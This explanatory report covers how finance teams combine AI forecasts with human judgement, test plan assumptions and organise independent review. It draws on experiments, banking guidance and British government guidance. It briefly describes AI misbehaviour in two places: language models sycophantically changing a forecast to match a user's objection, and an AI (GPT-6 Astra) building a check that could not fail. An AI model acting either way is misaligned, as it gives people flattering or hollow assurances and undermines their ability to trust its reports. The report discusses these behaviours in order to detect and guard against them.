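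In a model by Amin and colleagues, AI helps even someone who ignores the overlap between their own information and the AI's, as long as that overlap is small. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a strong enough one improves them. When most of the information overlaps, using either the person alone or the AI alone is always better than combining them. These results are theoretical, and the researchers did not measure the overlap in any finance team.

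Showing people how a forecast works seems safer than letting them edit its parts. Feddersen ran an online experiment with three versions of a sales-forecasting tool, using real Walmart data. Showing the trend, the weekly and yearly patterns and the effects of events reduced harmful changes to the forecast. Letting people adjust each of these parts separately led to the worst changes overall. Users were most satisfied with the version that showed none of this, so a company shouldn't choose a tool on user satisfaction alone.

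When an adjustment follows a recurring pattern, a team can test it on past data before using it. *CastClaw* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that does this. If a user proposes raising the December sales forecast by 10%, for example, the agent tries the rule on past periods, applies it only if it passes, and keeps a record of rejected rules. However, past data can't test an adjustment for a one-off event, such as the loss of a particular customer.

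Another option is to divide the forecasts between people and AI. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, also showing people the AI's predictions made little difference. A finance team could accept the AI's forecast for rent and spend its time on forecasts for new contracts. But the AI might be just as confident about the rent when the lease is about to end, so someone should still check for changes like that.

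### Limiting how far people can move

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts a little. Dietvorst and colleagues told 288 participants in their first experiment that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged. That share was 76% when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could change only half of the estimates, but by any amount.

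In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its estimates. When they could adjust the estimates by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, so the size of the limit made little difference.

A third experiment, with 818 people, measured accuracy after participants had tried one method and seen how well it worked. In the second round, those who chose limited adjustment missed by 17.9 points on average, those who adjusted freely by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. But people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered free adjustment.

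People who used the model's forecasts unchanged were off by 18.2 points, which was not significantly different from people who made limited adjustments. The adjustments themselves therefore did little or nothing to improve accuracy. Allowing limited adjustments helped because it persuaded people to use the model and prevented large mistakes.

The participants had the same information as the model, so limits on changes may work less well in a company than they did in the study. Since demand planners' large changes tended to help more than their small ones, a 2% limit could block the most useful changes and allow the rest. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

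A more suitable rule for finance might be to require evidence for any change to the forecast and a second person's agreement for a large one, with no fixed limit on the size of changes. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* advises forecasters to document and justify each change. No experiment has compared such a rule with a fixed limit in a finance team.

### Choosing a model instead of changing the number

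People can also use their judgement to choose between forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues had 693 participants, including 90 practitioners, work through 32 monthly data series. Some looked at graphs of forecasts from four statistical models and chose a model. Others said whether the data had a trend or a seasonal pattern, and the software picked the model that matched their answers.

The table gives two measures of error over the following year. The relative error compares each method's error with a naive forecast's average error on past data, so lower is better.

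| Method | Mean absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm chooses | 24.6% | 0.97 |
| Person chooses a model | 23.5% | 1.03 |
| Person identifies the patterns | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Average of all four models | 22.0% | 0.99 |
| Average of the algorithm's and the person's choices | 22.9% | 0.93 |
| Five people's choices combined | 21.7% | 0.90 |

One person chose among the four models about as well as the algorithm did, and was better at avoiding the worst one. Combining the person's choice with the algorithm's was more accurate than relying on the algorithm alone, and combining five people's choices was best on both measures. Practitioners did about as well as students, which suggests companies wouldn't need forecasting specialists for this. However, averaging all four models came close to the five people on percentage error without human judgement, so a company should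 try that first.

The participants didn't know what the data described, and the models were simple, so the experiment shows only how well people recognise patterns. Someone who knows that a product is being discontinued might choose better. Choosing a model makes it harder to invent a convenient number, but a manager who wants a high forecast can still pick the model that gives the highest one. A team can reduce that risk by hiding the totals while people decide which patterns should continue.

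### Using an AI forecast to check managers

An AI forecast can also expose numbers that managers have deliberately skewed. The American Accounting Association's *Does Involving Managers in Budgets Lead to More Pessimistic Forecasts?* explains budgetary slack, in which managers understate revenue or overstate costs to get easier targets. FM magazine's *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts' bias perception* (2021) describes managers who hide good news early in the year to keep resources, then forecast too high later to avoid intervention by senior management.

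Löhlein, Schäffer and Wiegmann studied two multinationals, a chemical company and an information technology company. Both companies used an algorithm at headquarters to produce a forecast, then compared it with the business units' own forecasts. At the chemical company, managers then had to justify any difference, which revealed problems sooner. At the technology company, forecasters also talked to managers and added what they learned to the algorithm's calculations.

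Both companies kept the business units' forecasts, because local managers knew about events that the algorithm didn't. The researchers found that people came to see the forecasts as more neutral and trustworthy, but the article gives no figures on whether accuracy improved.

An unadjusted forecast can also serve as a check on committees. In Australia, a committee of government and industry experts adjusted statistical forecasts of tourism by consensus. OTexts reports that the committee's published forecasts for domestic tourism were too optimistic, and remained so after a 2008 analysis had pointed this out. It raises the possibility that the committee had confused forecasts with targets. Keeping the original statistical forecast beside the published one makes repeated optimism easier to see.

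A division's forecast can differ from the AI's even when its manager isn't shading the number. For example, the division might forecast $90 million against the AI's $98 million because it just lost a customer. Finance can check that explanation and whether the division's past forecasts have repeatedly been too low. Comparing the two forecasts is a weaker check if the AI relies on sales estimates from the same managers, because any shading in those estimates carries over into its forecast.

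Managers should also submit their numbers before they see the AI's. Otherwise, a manager who expects $90 million might submit $97 million to avoid an argument, and headquarters would lose the warning it needed.

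## Which ways of testing assumptions find errors?

Checking a forecast against past results has the best evidence behind it, although the gain is small. In experiments on real sales forecasts by small American firms, it made forecasts more accurate, while thinking through scenarios beforehand did not. Imagining that a plan has failed makes people less confident in it and can reveal risks they would otherwise miss, but researchers haven't shown that it improves revenue forecasts. Language models can help when asked to look for flaws, but they are much less useful if they change their answer whenever a user objects.

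### One plan tested four ways

Suppose a company sells a yearly subscription for €1,000, and an AI tool has drafted next year's plan. In the plan, the company starts with 10,000 customers, keeps 90% of them, adds 1,500 new ones and has costs of €10.2 million.

Revenue = (10,000 × 0.90 + 1,500) × €1,000 = €10.5 million

The plan therefore shows a profit of €300,000.

An assumption list sets out everything that has to be true for that figure to be right. Retention, new customers, price and costs are easy to list because each has its own cell in the spreadsheet. Other assumptions are built into the formula, which here includes a full year's payments from every new customer and no payments from customers who leave during the year. If customers actually pay monthly, and they join and leave evenly over the year, the average new or departing customer pays for six months. Revenue is then €10.25 million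 and profit only €50,000, although none of the four inputs has changed.

Each item on the list needs a source and preferably an early warning sign. Seufert (2026), in *AI Will Not Solve Weak Forecasting. It Will Reveal It*, suggests asking which driver changed before the financial number did. In his invented example, expected sales look stable while product use in an important group of customers falls by 18%. This is professional advice rather than a tested method, but if this company followed it, it would check how often customers log in before trusting the 90%.

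Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Plan | Break-even value | Profit or loss if 5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 90% | 87% | −€150,000 |
| New customers | 1,500 | 1,200 | +€225,000 |
| Price | €1,000 | €971 | −€225,000 |
| Costs | €10.2 million | €10.5 million | −€210,000 |

Testing each input over the range in which it has varied in the past is better than changing them all by the same percentage. Equal changes make price look like the most dangerous assumption here and new customers the safest, even though the company sets its own price and the number of new customers could easily fall 30% short, which would mean a loss of €150,000.

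Changing one input at a time also misses the combined effect of problems that occur together. With 88% retention alone, the company still makes €100,000, and with 1,350 new customers alone, it makes €150,000. With both, it loses €50,000. Both might well happen if a competitor cut its price, because that would draw customers away and make new ones harder to win. A useful scenario starts with an event like that and works out its effect on every input. If the company responded by lowering its own price to €980, kept 86% of its customers and won 1,200 new ones, it would lose nearly €600,000.

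The team can also start with a loss and work backwards. At €1,000 each, the company needs 10,200 customers to break even, 300 fewer than planned, so the team has to ask what could cause a shortfall that large. Perhaps one reseller manages 400 of the customers the company expects to keep. Losing that reseller would cut retention to 86% and turn the planned profit into a loss of €100,000.

These calculations show how much an error would cost, but not whether the plan contains one. If retention has been 86% for the past three years, someone has to look up the record to find that out, because even fifty scenarios won't reveal it.

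### Scenarios and past results in real sales forecasts

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested the use of both scenarios and past records on real forecasts. They asked 6,594 American firms that used the same payments company to forecast the revenue they would receive through it over the next three months, then compared the forecasts with the payment records. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of the actual figure, although most carried a gift-card reward for doing so.

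In the scenario experiment, about half of the respondents had to describe a range of outcomes, from lowest to highest, and give each a probability before making their forecast. The others answered the same questions afterwards. Across 2,480 responses, describing the range first had no detectable effect on bias, the size of errors or overconfidence. The share of forecasts within 10% of the result was 0.6 percentage points lower in the group that described the range first, and the margin of error is consistent with an improvement of at most about 2.5 points.

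That is a disappointing result for scenario analysis, but the exercise was a minimal form of it. Owners gave numbers without having to name causes, and nobody challenged them. Most ran very small businesses, with median annual revenue of $72,000. A finance team that builds its scenarios around events might do better. Bloom and colleagues also registered only the experiment on past records in advance, not this one.

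Firms that gave wide ranges later made larger errors, so an approver could use the width of a range to decide which forecasts need more attention. But 39% of actual results fell outside the range, so the lowest scenario is a poor guide to how bad results could be.

Looking up past sales worked better. Bloom and colleagues asked a random half of respondents to open their payments dashboard and report their last three months' revenue just before forecasting. This took about 45 seconds and cut average over-optimism by about a third. It also raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the actual result from 17% to about 19%. The benefit had disappeared by the next survey, which suggests that a company should put past results on the forecasting form instead of relying on people to look them up.

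### Comparing a plan with similar cases

A company can extend this check to past plans like the current one, a method often called reference-class forecasting. The team chooses a group of past cases before looking at how they turned out, then collects what each plan assumed and what happened. It sees where the new plan falls among those results and departs from them only for a reason it can document.

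Suppose the company planned for 90% retention in each of the past five years and achieved 88%, 87%, 89%, 86% and 88%. At the average of 87.6%, profit would be €60,000 instead of €300,000. A manager who wants to keep 90% has to explain what will be different next year. A new contract that locks customers in for two years might justify the higher figure, but a general feeling that service has improved would not.

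Choosing the cases is difficult. The company's own five years of records cover only its existing kind of customer, so they may be a poor guide if it has just entered another country. Other companies' launches there might be more relevant, but their records are harder to get, and a manager could pick the ones that support his number.

The closest evidence for using past cases comes from a study of broader forecasting training. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) describes research by Moore and colleagues on a forecasting tournament about world events. One hour of training halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted into the following year. The training covered past frequencies, averaging several judgements, simple models and common biases, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from using past cases. The forecasters were also only about 3% overconfident overall,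 which left little to correct.

Even two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). But the Behavioural Insights Team cites a study in which training helped overconfident intelligence analysts while making underconfident ones even less sure of themselves on some tasks.

People who learn to use past data may still not apply it to their own plans. Bloom and colleagues gave some business owners up to ten practice forecasts for invented businesses. After each one, owners saw a suggested answer that gave half the weight to the latest quarter and a sixth to each of the three before it. Their errors on the exercises fell by almost half, but their forecasts for their own firms didn't improve. Bloom and colleagues' other results suggest that owners were too confident that they already knew their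 own business.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), where he argued that projects fail partly because people with doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning.

In a premortem of the subscription plan, the team reads the plan, and the leader announces that it is the end of next year and the company has lost €500,000. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the loss, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the person in charge, until they have read every reason. The person in charge then reviews the reasons and changes the plan where necessary.

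A famous claim about premortems overstates the evidence. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and it did not assess whether those reasons were any good.

The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and the others brainstormed. Expert judges, who didn't know which method a team had used, found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better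 changes to the plan. These teams also identified more of the serious problems that the real project had unexpectedly run into.

Other experiments mainly measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found, in an experiment with 53 students, that a premortem also lowered confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between groups and individuals, so an analyst working alone could probably use the method.

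Lowering a team's confidence improves its forecast only if the team was overconfident. Suppose the subscription plan has a 70% chance of making a profit. A premortem that lowers the team's estimate from 90% to 70% makes the estimate more accurate, but one that lowers it from 70% to 50% makes it less accurate.

Some evidence from outside finance suggests that premortems improve what people do. *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis by Peabody, followed 52 army cadets working in teams on six short field exercises. When teams used a premortem instead of the standard military method, they made fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer. Two further experiments in the thesis compared premortems with asking people for the worst case. The premortem produced more reasons in only one of them.

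Premortems can also direct attention to the wrong causes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Premortems reduced their confidence, but also led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to try to improve their results. For the subscription plan, a team might blame the economy and never mention its own price increase. The leader could guard against this by asking everyone for at least one cause that the company controls, although Gandhi did not test this.

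Practitioners disagree about how openly to run a premortem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that in government, news of a premortem can leak and undermine support for a strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to water a plan down. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. A finance team that did the same could not later check which of its warnings came true. By contrast, EFCOG, a group of American energy contractors, was able to review 39 premortems held over nearly eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the technique was much better at bringing out risks, although this was an in-house judgement, not an experimental result.

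### Questioning a plan before accepting it

To argue the opposite, an analyst writes down a single claim, such as "we will keep 90% of our customers", assumes it is wrong, lists the strongest reasons why, and then decides whether to change the number. Unlike a premortem, this exercise can also show that a forecast is too low. The Behavioural Insights Team lists the exercise among techniques for reducing confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what we already believe.

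Software can show people a similar question before they accept an AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people doing writing tasks such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a draft, along with a plan of the steps it would follow. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

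The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Adding what-if questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose by asking its staff might pick the less effective kind.

The subscription plan suggests why the two could differ. Asking "What if retention were 87%?" would not reveal that the formula assumes payment for a full year, but asking "What does this plan take for granted?" might. The result may not carry over to budgets, though, because a what-if question about a spreadsheet has an exact numerical answer, and one about a writing task seldom does.

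Prompts like these don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which making people commit to a judgement first reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations did. However, three such methods failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who didn't enjoy demanding thought. In five other experiments, with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A budget tool might therefore help more by linking the 90% to last year's customer records than by adding another paragraph about why 90% is reasonable.

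### Appointed critics and rival plans

Another option is to assign someone to oppose the plan. The group names the critic before the meeting and gives them the data and the list of assumptions. The critic presents the strongest case against the plan, the group answers each point, and someone notes which answers are supported by evidence. The critic then drops the role so that nobody mistakes the arguments for the critic's own opinion.

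According to research reviewed in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), appointed critics can improve group decisions, but their objections lack authenticity and can make the group less accepting of the critics. Colleagues can dismiss an argument more easily if they know the speaker was told to make it. A junior analyst appointed to criticise the CFO's plan also has good reason to go easy on it, partly because the analyst isn't independent of the CFO.

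Building two rival plans lets a group test its assumptions without anyone having to attack a colleague's work. Two people start from the same data but make opposite assumptions about the most important uncertainty, and each builds a complete plan. The group compares the plans, finds the assumptions on which they differ, and looks for evidence about those assumptions before choosing one plan or combining the two.

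Suppose the rival plan cuts the subscription price to €950 and assumes 94% retention and 1,700 new customers. Revenue would be about €10.55 million and, if costs stay the same, profit would be €345,000. The two plans differ by only €45,000 in profit, but they use different assumptions about how customers respond to price. The company could test those assumptions by offering the discount to a few hundred randomly chosen customers, which would be more useful than arguing over the totals.

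AI makes a rival plan easy to produce, but having one doesn't ensure that people will choose well. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI that also critiqued its own suggestions and offered alternatives. Their work showed signs of more critical thinking, but the study didn't measure whether their shortlists were better. Two plans from the same model may also share a mistake, such as the full-year payment assumption, so it would be safer for a person to write the second plan's assumptions.

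### Language models as critics

Using an AI critic avoids one problem with appointing a person, who may lose colleagues' goodwill. Lee and colleagues tested an AI critic with 12 groups of four. Each group had three "senior" members and one "junior" member, whose pay supposedly depended on the seniors' opinion. The groups discussed promotions and contract partners online. In one of each group's two tasks, GPT-4o added a counterargument after about every eight messages.

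With the AI critic, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The junior members did not feel significantly safer speaking up. The experiment did not measure whether the decisions were better, and people can be satisfied with a discussion that leads to a bad budget.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, did measure accuracy. They gave 138 groups of three people a hiring problem in which each member knew something about the candidates that the others didn't, and the groups could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to any of the candidates'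 ratings.

With AI, 57% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 33% without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. When it wrote to the whole group, members also shared more of the information that only one of them had, mentioning an average of 2.3 such facts about the best candidate instead of 1.7.

In budget meetings, too, people often don't share relevant information that only they have. An account manager may know that the reseller is unhappy, while someone in marketing knows that a popular introductory offer ends in June. An AI that prompts both to share what they know could improve the retention forecast, even without expertise in retention.

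The experiment doesn't show how much the criticism itself helped, because the AI also wrote summaries and encouraged quiet members. Since a group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate, some of the gain may have come from the AI helping people agree. Córdova and colleagues also tested strangers on a problem with one correct answer, so a team that has argued about the same budget for years may respond differently.

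Asking an AI to look for flawed assumptions can reveal errors it would otherwise leave unmentioned. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave 15 language models questions that contained a flawed premise, and most seldom pointed out the flaw unless asked. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 4% of the time unprompted and 74% of the time when asked. These models are now old, and newer ones may raise more objections unprompted. It still makes sense to ask an AI which assumptions in the budget are wrong before asking it to write the commentary.

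A model can also look for problems before it writes a plan. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote plans for 100 tasks with and without an instruction to foresee what could go wrong. The instruction reduced failures by an average of about 1.5 per plan, and delayed failures, which show up only later in a plan, by about 0.6. The tasks were not budgets, and a simulation could work out whether each plan would fail, but a company cannot use a simulation to find out whether its customers will renew.

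Language models can also produce premortem reasons. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared GPT-4's reasons for one plan's failure with students' reasons, but only qualitatively, and they describe the comparison as a first step. A sensible approach is for people to write their own lists before asking the AI what they have missed, since seeing an AI's list first might steer everyone towards the same risks.

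### When the model gives way

Some users test an AI forecast by objecting to it and seeing whether the model changes its answer. This works only if the model changes its answer more often when the forecast is wrong than when it is right. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a changed answer may show only that the user sounded doubtful.

If the CFO tells the tool that 90% retention looks too high, it might lower the figure to 86%, which would turn a profit of €300,000 into a loss of €100,000. If she says instead that 90% looks too low, it might just as readily raise the figure to 94%, for a profit of €700,000, and neither change would give her any information about her customers.

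Bayes' rule shows how little she learns. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the original assumption is wrong. The probability that it is wrong, given that the model changed its answer, is:

P(wrong | change) = 0.3 × P(change | wrong) / [0.3 × P(change | wrong) + 0.7 × P(change | right)]

If the model changes its answer when challenged 90% of the time when it is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right, a change raises the probability that the original answer was wrong only from 30% to 33%. If the model changes only 10% of its right answers, the probability rises to 79%, so a change is a serious warning. A model that never changes its answer is no better as a test than one that always does, because both have the same flaw as the spreadsheet check described earlier, which could not fail.

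The CFO can test whether the model simply agrees with her by starting two new conversations with the same data, saying in one that the forecast seems too high and in the other that it seems too low. If the model agrees both times, she should ignore both revisions. A better approach is to ask which record or calculation supports the 90% figure, without hinting at the answer she expects. If the model reports that the figure leaves out customers who cancelled in their first month, she can check that in the accounts. If the accounts confirm it, she has a reason to make the change even if the model would have agreed with her anyway.

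### Matching the method to the error

For the subscription plan, a team with only an hour should probably start by comparing the 90% with past retention and listing what the formula assumes. Both are quick, and either could reveal an error that accounts for most of the planned profit. A premortem makes more sense once the arithmetic is right, because it is best at bringing out what people know but haven't said.

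| Possible error | Method to try | What the best evidence found | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate out of line with past results | Comparison with the record | Slightly more accurate forecasts | Small firms' sales forecasts |
| An assumption hidden in the formula | Questions about assumptions | Less over-reliance on AI | Writing tasks |
| A risk that nobody has mentioned | Premortem | More and better risks | Engineering plan |
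| Facts scattered among colleagues | AI-assisted discussion | More correct group decisions | Hiring exercise |
| Several inputs going wrong together | Combined scenarios | No gain in accuracy | Small firms' sales forecasts |

Combined scenarios are worth using despite that last result. A company can use them to work out how much cash it would need if a competitor cut its prices, even if they don't make the central forecast more accurate.

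None of these experiments used a company's real budget. Bloom and colleagues came closest, but they measured effects only on three-month revenue forecasts, which owners usually made without a finance team or anyone to approve the number. Rival plans have the weakest support, and the case for using them on a budget is mainly theoretical.

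## How should the review of an AI-assisted forecast be organised?

Before the approver sees the forecast, someone who did not make it should check it, starting with the data and assumptions. That person needs enough standing to get the number changed. American bank regulators and the British government both recommend roughly this arrangement, but their guidance gives no figures on how many errors it catches. The best evidence that outside review helps comes from national budgets. Adding more reviewers often helps less than people expect, because reviewers can miss the same errors.

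### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use models to estimate loan losses and decide how much capital to hold, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle for checking models is "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the knowledge, standing and independence to get a model changed.

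The Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and a review can fail if any one of them is missing. For example, an analyst might raise a $98 million revenue forecast to $104 million because a customer has promised an order. A sales director reviewing this change could judge the promise well but may want a particular answer. A trainee accountant has no stake in the answer but may not know how often such orders slip. An experienced accountant may spot the problem and report it, but the CFO may ignore her.

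Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validated a model (tested whether it worked as intended) generally had no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing, but an independent person had to review their work. Banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve added that review also matters in good times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic.

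On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but gives less guidance on independence. Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective, and banks should watch for conflicting incentives between model developers and validators. But the quality of validation now depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk function. SR 26-2 also drops the annual review and lets each bank decide how often to check a model.

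A finance team would do better to keep the 2011 rule, because anyone can tell whether the reviewer built the forecast. Rigour is hard to judge in advance, especially for a team that is late with its forecast. The case for the change is that a separate validation department can approve everything it receives, and a small bank may employ only two people who understand a model.

The new guidance also leaves out much of what finance teams now use. It covers complex quantitative models, which would include many machine-learning forecasts, but excludes generative AI, agents and simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A budget that a chatbot drafted in Excel could therefore be excluded both as generative AI and as simple arithmetic. The broader 2011 definition covered even methods based entirely on expert judgement, as long as they produced a number. The Federal Reserve lets banks choose suitable controls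 for tools outside the new guidance under their own risk management.

SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. There was no sign of that request by early December 2026. On 4 November, however, the OCC gave its examiners a framework meant mainly for generative AI and agents. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, and sets no new requirements for banks.

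Under the framework, controls could depend on what a system can do rather than on how advanced it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). Similarly, an assistant that drafts commentary on a forecast needs less control than an agent whose forecast automatically triggers orders in the purchasing system.

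### Four roles in British government

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to checking its own analysis, is more specific about who does what. It defines four roles, which a company could fill as follows for a quarterly forecast.

| Role | Job | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks for the analysis and explains what it is for | CFO |
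| Analyst | Does the work and checks it | Planning analyst |
| Assurer | Reviews those checks, adds more and reports errors | Accountant from another team |
| Approver | Questions both of them and confirms that the checks were adequate | CFO |

One person can fill several roles on a quick or simple job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. Here, the CFO can be both commissioner and approver. But if she has already promised the board a hiring plan that needs $104 million of revenue, the assurer may be the only person with no stake in the result. If a committee fills a role, one member is still accountable for it.

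The Government Analysis Function also recommends a log of assumptions, separate from the logs of decisions and data. Each entry describes the assumption, estimates its effect and reliability, and records when and why someone made it and who signed it off. This gives a reviewer something specific to check. For the promised order, the entry might read: "$6 million order, promised by phone on 3 December, no contract. Without it, revenue is $98 million."

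How much checking a piece of work needs depends on factors such as the importance of the decision, the complexity of the analysis and whether the method has been used before. Old work reused for a new purpose may need fresh checks. When a team runs the same analysis repeatedly, assurers should concentrate on version control and on each run's data and settings. For a quarterly forecast, the assurer can therefore examine the whole method once and then look mainly at what has changed.

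If there is too little time for adequate checks, the analyst deals with the greatest risks first and tells the commissioner which ones remain. The analysis then comes with a written statement of its known limitations. This improves on common practice in finance, where a CFO may be unable to tell a checked forecast from an unchecked one.

The AQuA Book classes most AI as a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot see or easily understand, and gives advice for each stage of working with one. It advises the commissioner and analyst to discuss whether such a model suits the problem before choosing it. Because the assurer can't follow the calculation, assurance depends more on the design of the work and on subject experts checking the output. The book also advises the analyst to keep some data back for testing and to consider automatic warnings for odd behaviour.

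The assurer then has to check that these warnings work, because AI-built checks can be useless. GPT-6 Astra, for example, built a check that could not fail. Finally, the approver is responsible for confirming that the team has dealt with the risks of using a black-box model. She may also ask for regular reports on whether the model's performance is getting worse.

This advice fits a machine-learning model better than a chatbot, because a company decides when to retrain its own model, while a chatbot's supplier may change the software between quarters. To detect such changes, the company can keep a set of past forecasting tasks, based on its unpublished figures, and run them again after every update.

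### The West Coast franchise and Zillow

The AQuA Book was written partly because of a mistake in a competition to run a railway. In August 2012, Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would replace Virgin as operator of the West Coast main line, which runs from London to Scotland. Seven weeks later, it cancelled the competition. An official inquiry led by Sam Laidlaw, chief executive of the energy company Centrica, reported that December.

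Much of the trouble came from the loan that each bidder had to make available in case its revenue fell short. A riskier bid required a larger loan. Officials calculated the amounts with a model that the department had built for another purpose, and they mistakenly treated its results as including inflation. With inflation of 2.5% a year, £100 million at today's prices becomes £128 million in ten years, so this made the loans too small. Officials then used discretion in setting the final amounts, although the department's guidance to bidders did not allow for it.

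Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in February 2013 that the failure would cost taxpayers at least £50 million. It found that no single person had been in charge throughout, and that the department had not acted on its lawyers' advice or on early warning signs. So some people had raised concerns but lacked the influence to stop the process. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed the government's models, and a working group set up afterwards wrote the first AQuA Book.

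Nobody used AI for the West Coast calculation, but an AI assistant could easily make the same mistake with inflation. Both sets of guidance also address the decision to reuse the model. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and suggests further analysis first.

Zillow bought homes, repaired them and tried to resell them within months, so each offer depended on an algorithm's forecast of the resale price. On 2 November 2021, the company told shareholders that it was closing this business. In the third quarter, it had reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had been far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

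Zillow's losses are well documented, but it is less clear whether its staff could challenge the algorithm. According to the Wall Street Journal and a shareholder lawsuit in Seattle, managers trying to buy homes faster raised the algorithm's offers and gave pricing analysts less freedom to lower them. These allegations rely on former employees and unnamed insiders, while Zillow blamed unpredictable prices in its letter to shareholders.

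Zillow could measure its forecast error at every resale, so it could have had a rule that automatically cut purchases once recent errors passed a limit. This would have helped whether competent reviewers lacked influence, as alleged, or reviewers had influence and still failed to stop the losses. Such a rule doesn't depend on a junior analyst winning an argument, although managers can still switch it off.

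### Does outside review make forecasts more accurate?

Governments have a reason to overestimate economic growth, because a higher growth forecast implies more tax revenue and so more room to spend. In a sample of 24 countries, official budget forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 0.28% of GDP one year ahead and 0.93% two years ahead. Many countries have therefore set up fiscal councils, which are independent public bodies that check the government's budget forecasts or produce their own.

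The largest recent study, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), found that these councils reduced errors in forecasts of economic growth, government revenue and government spending, by amounts the researchers judged large enough to matter economically. The study used budget forecasts from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Because countries introduced councils in different years, the researchers could compare changes in forecast errors in countries that had just gained a council with changes elsewhere.

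This design is stronger than comparing countries that have councils with countries that don't, but it can't rule out every other explanation. A government may set up a council and tighten its budget rules in the same year. It may also set up the council just after a crisis, when forecast errors are unusually large and likely to shrink anyway. Smaller errors also don't necessarily mean less optimism, because a council could reduce both overestimates and underestimates.

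Earlier evidence was weaker. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), written for the International Monetary Fund, found tentative signs that countries with councils had more accurate and possibly less optimistic forecasts. It warned that the councils' effect was hard to measure because many were new and they differed greatly between countries.

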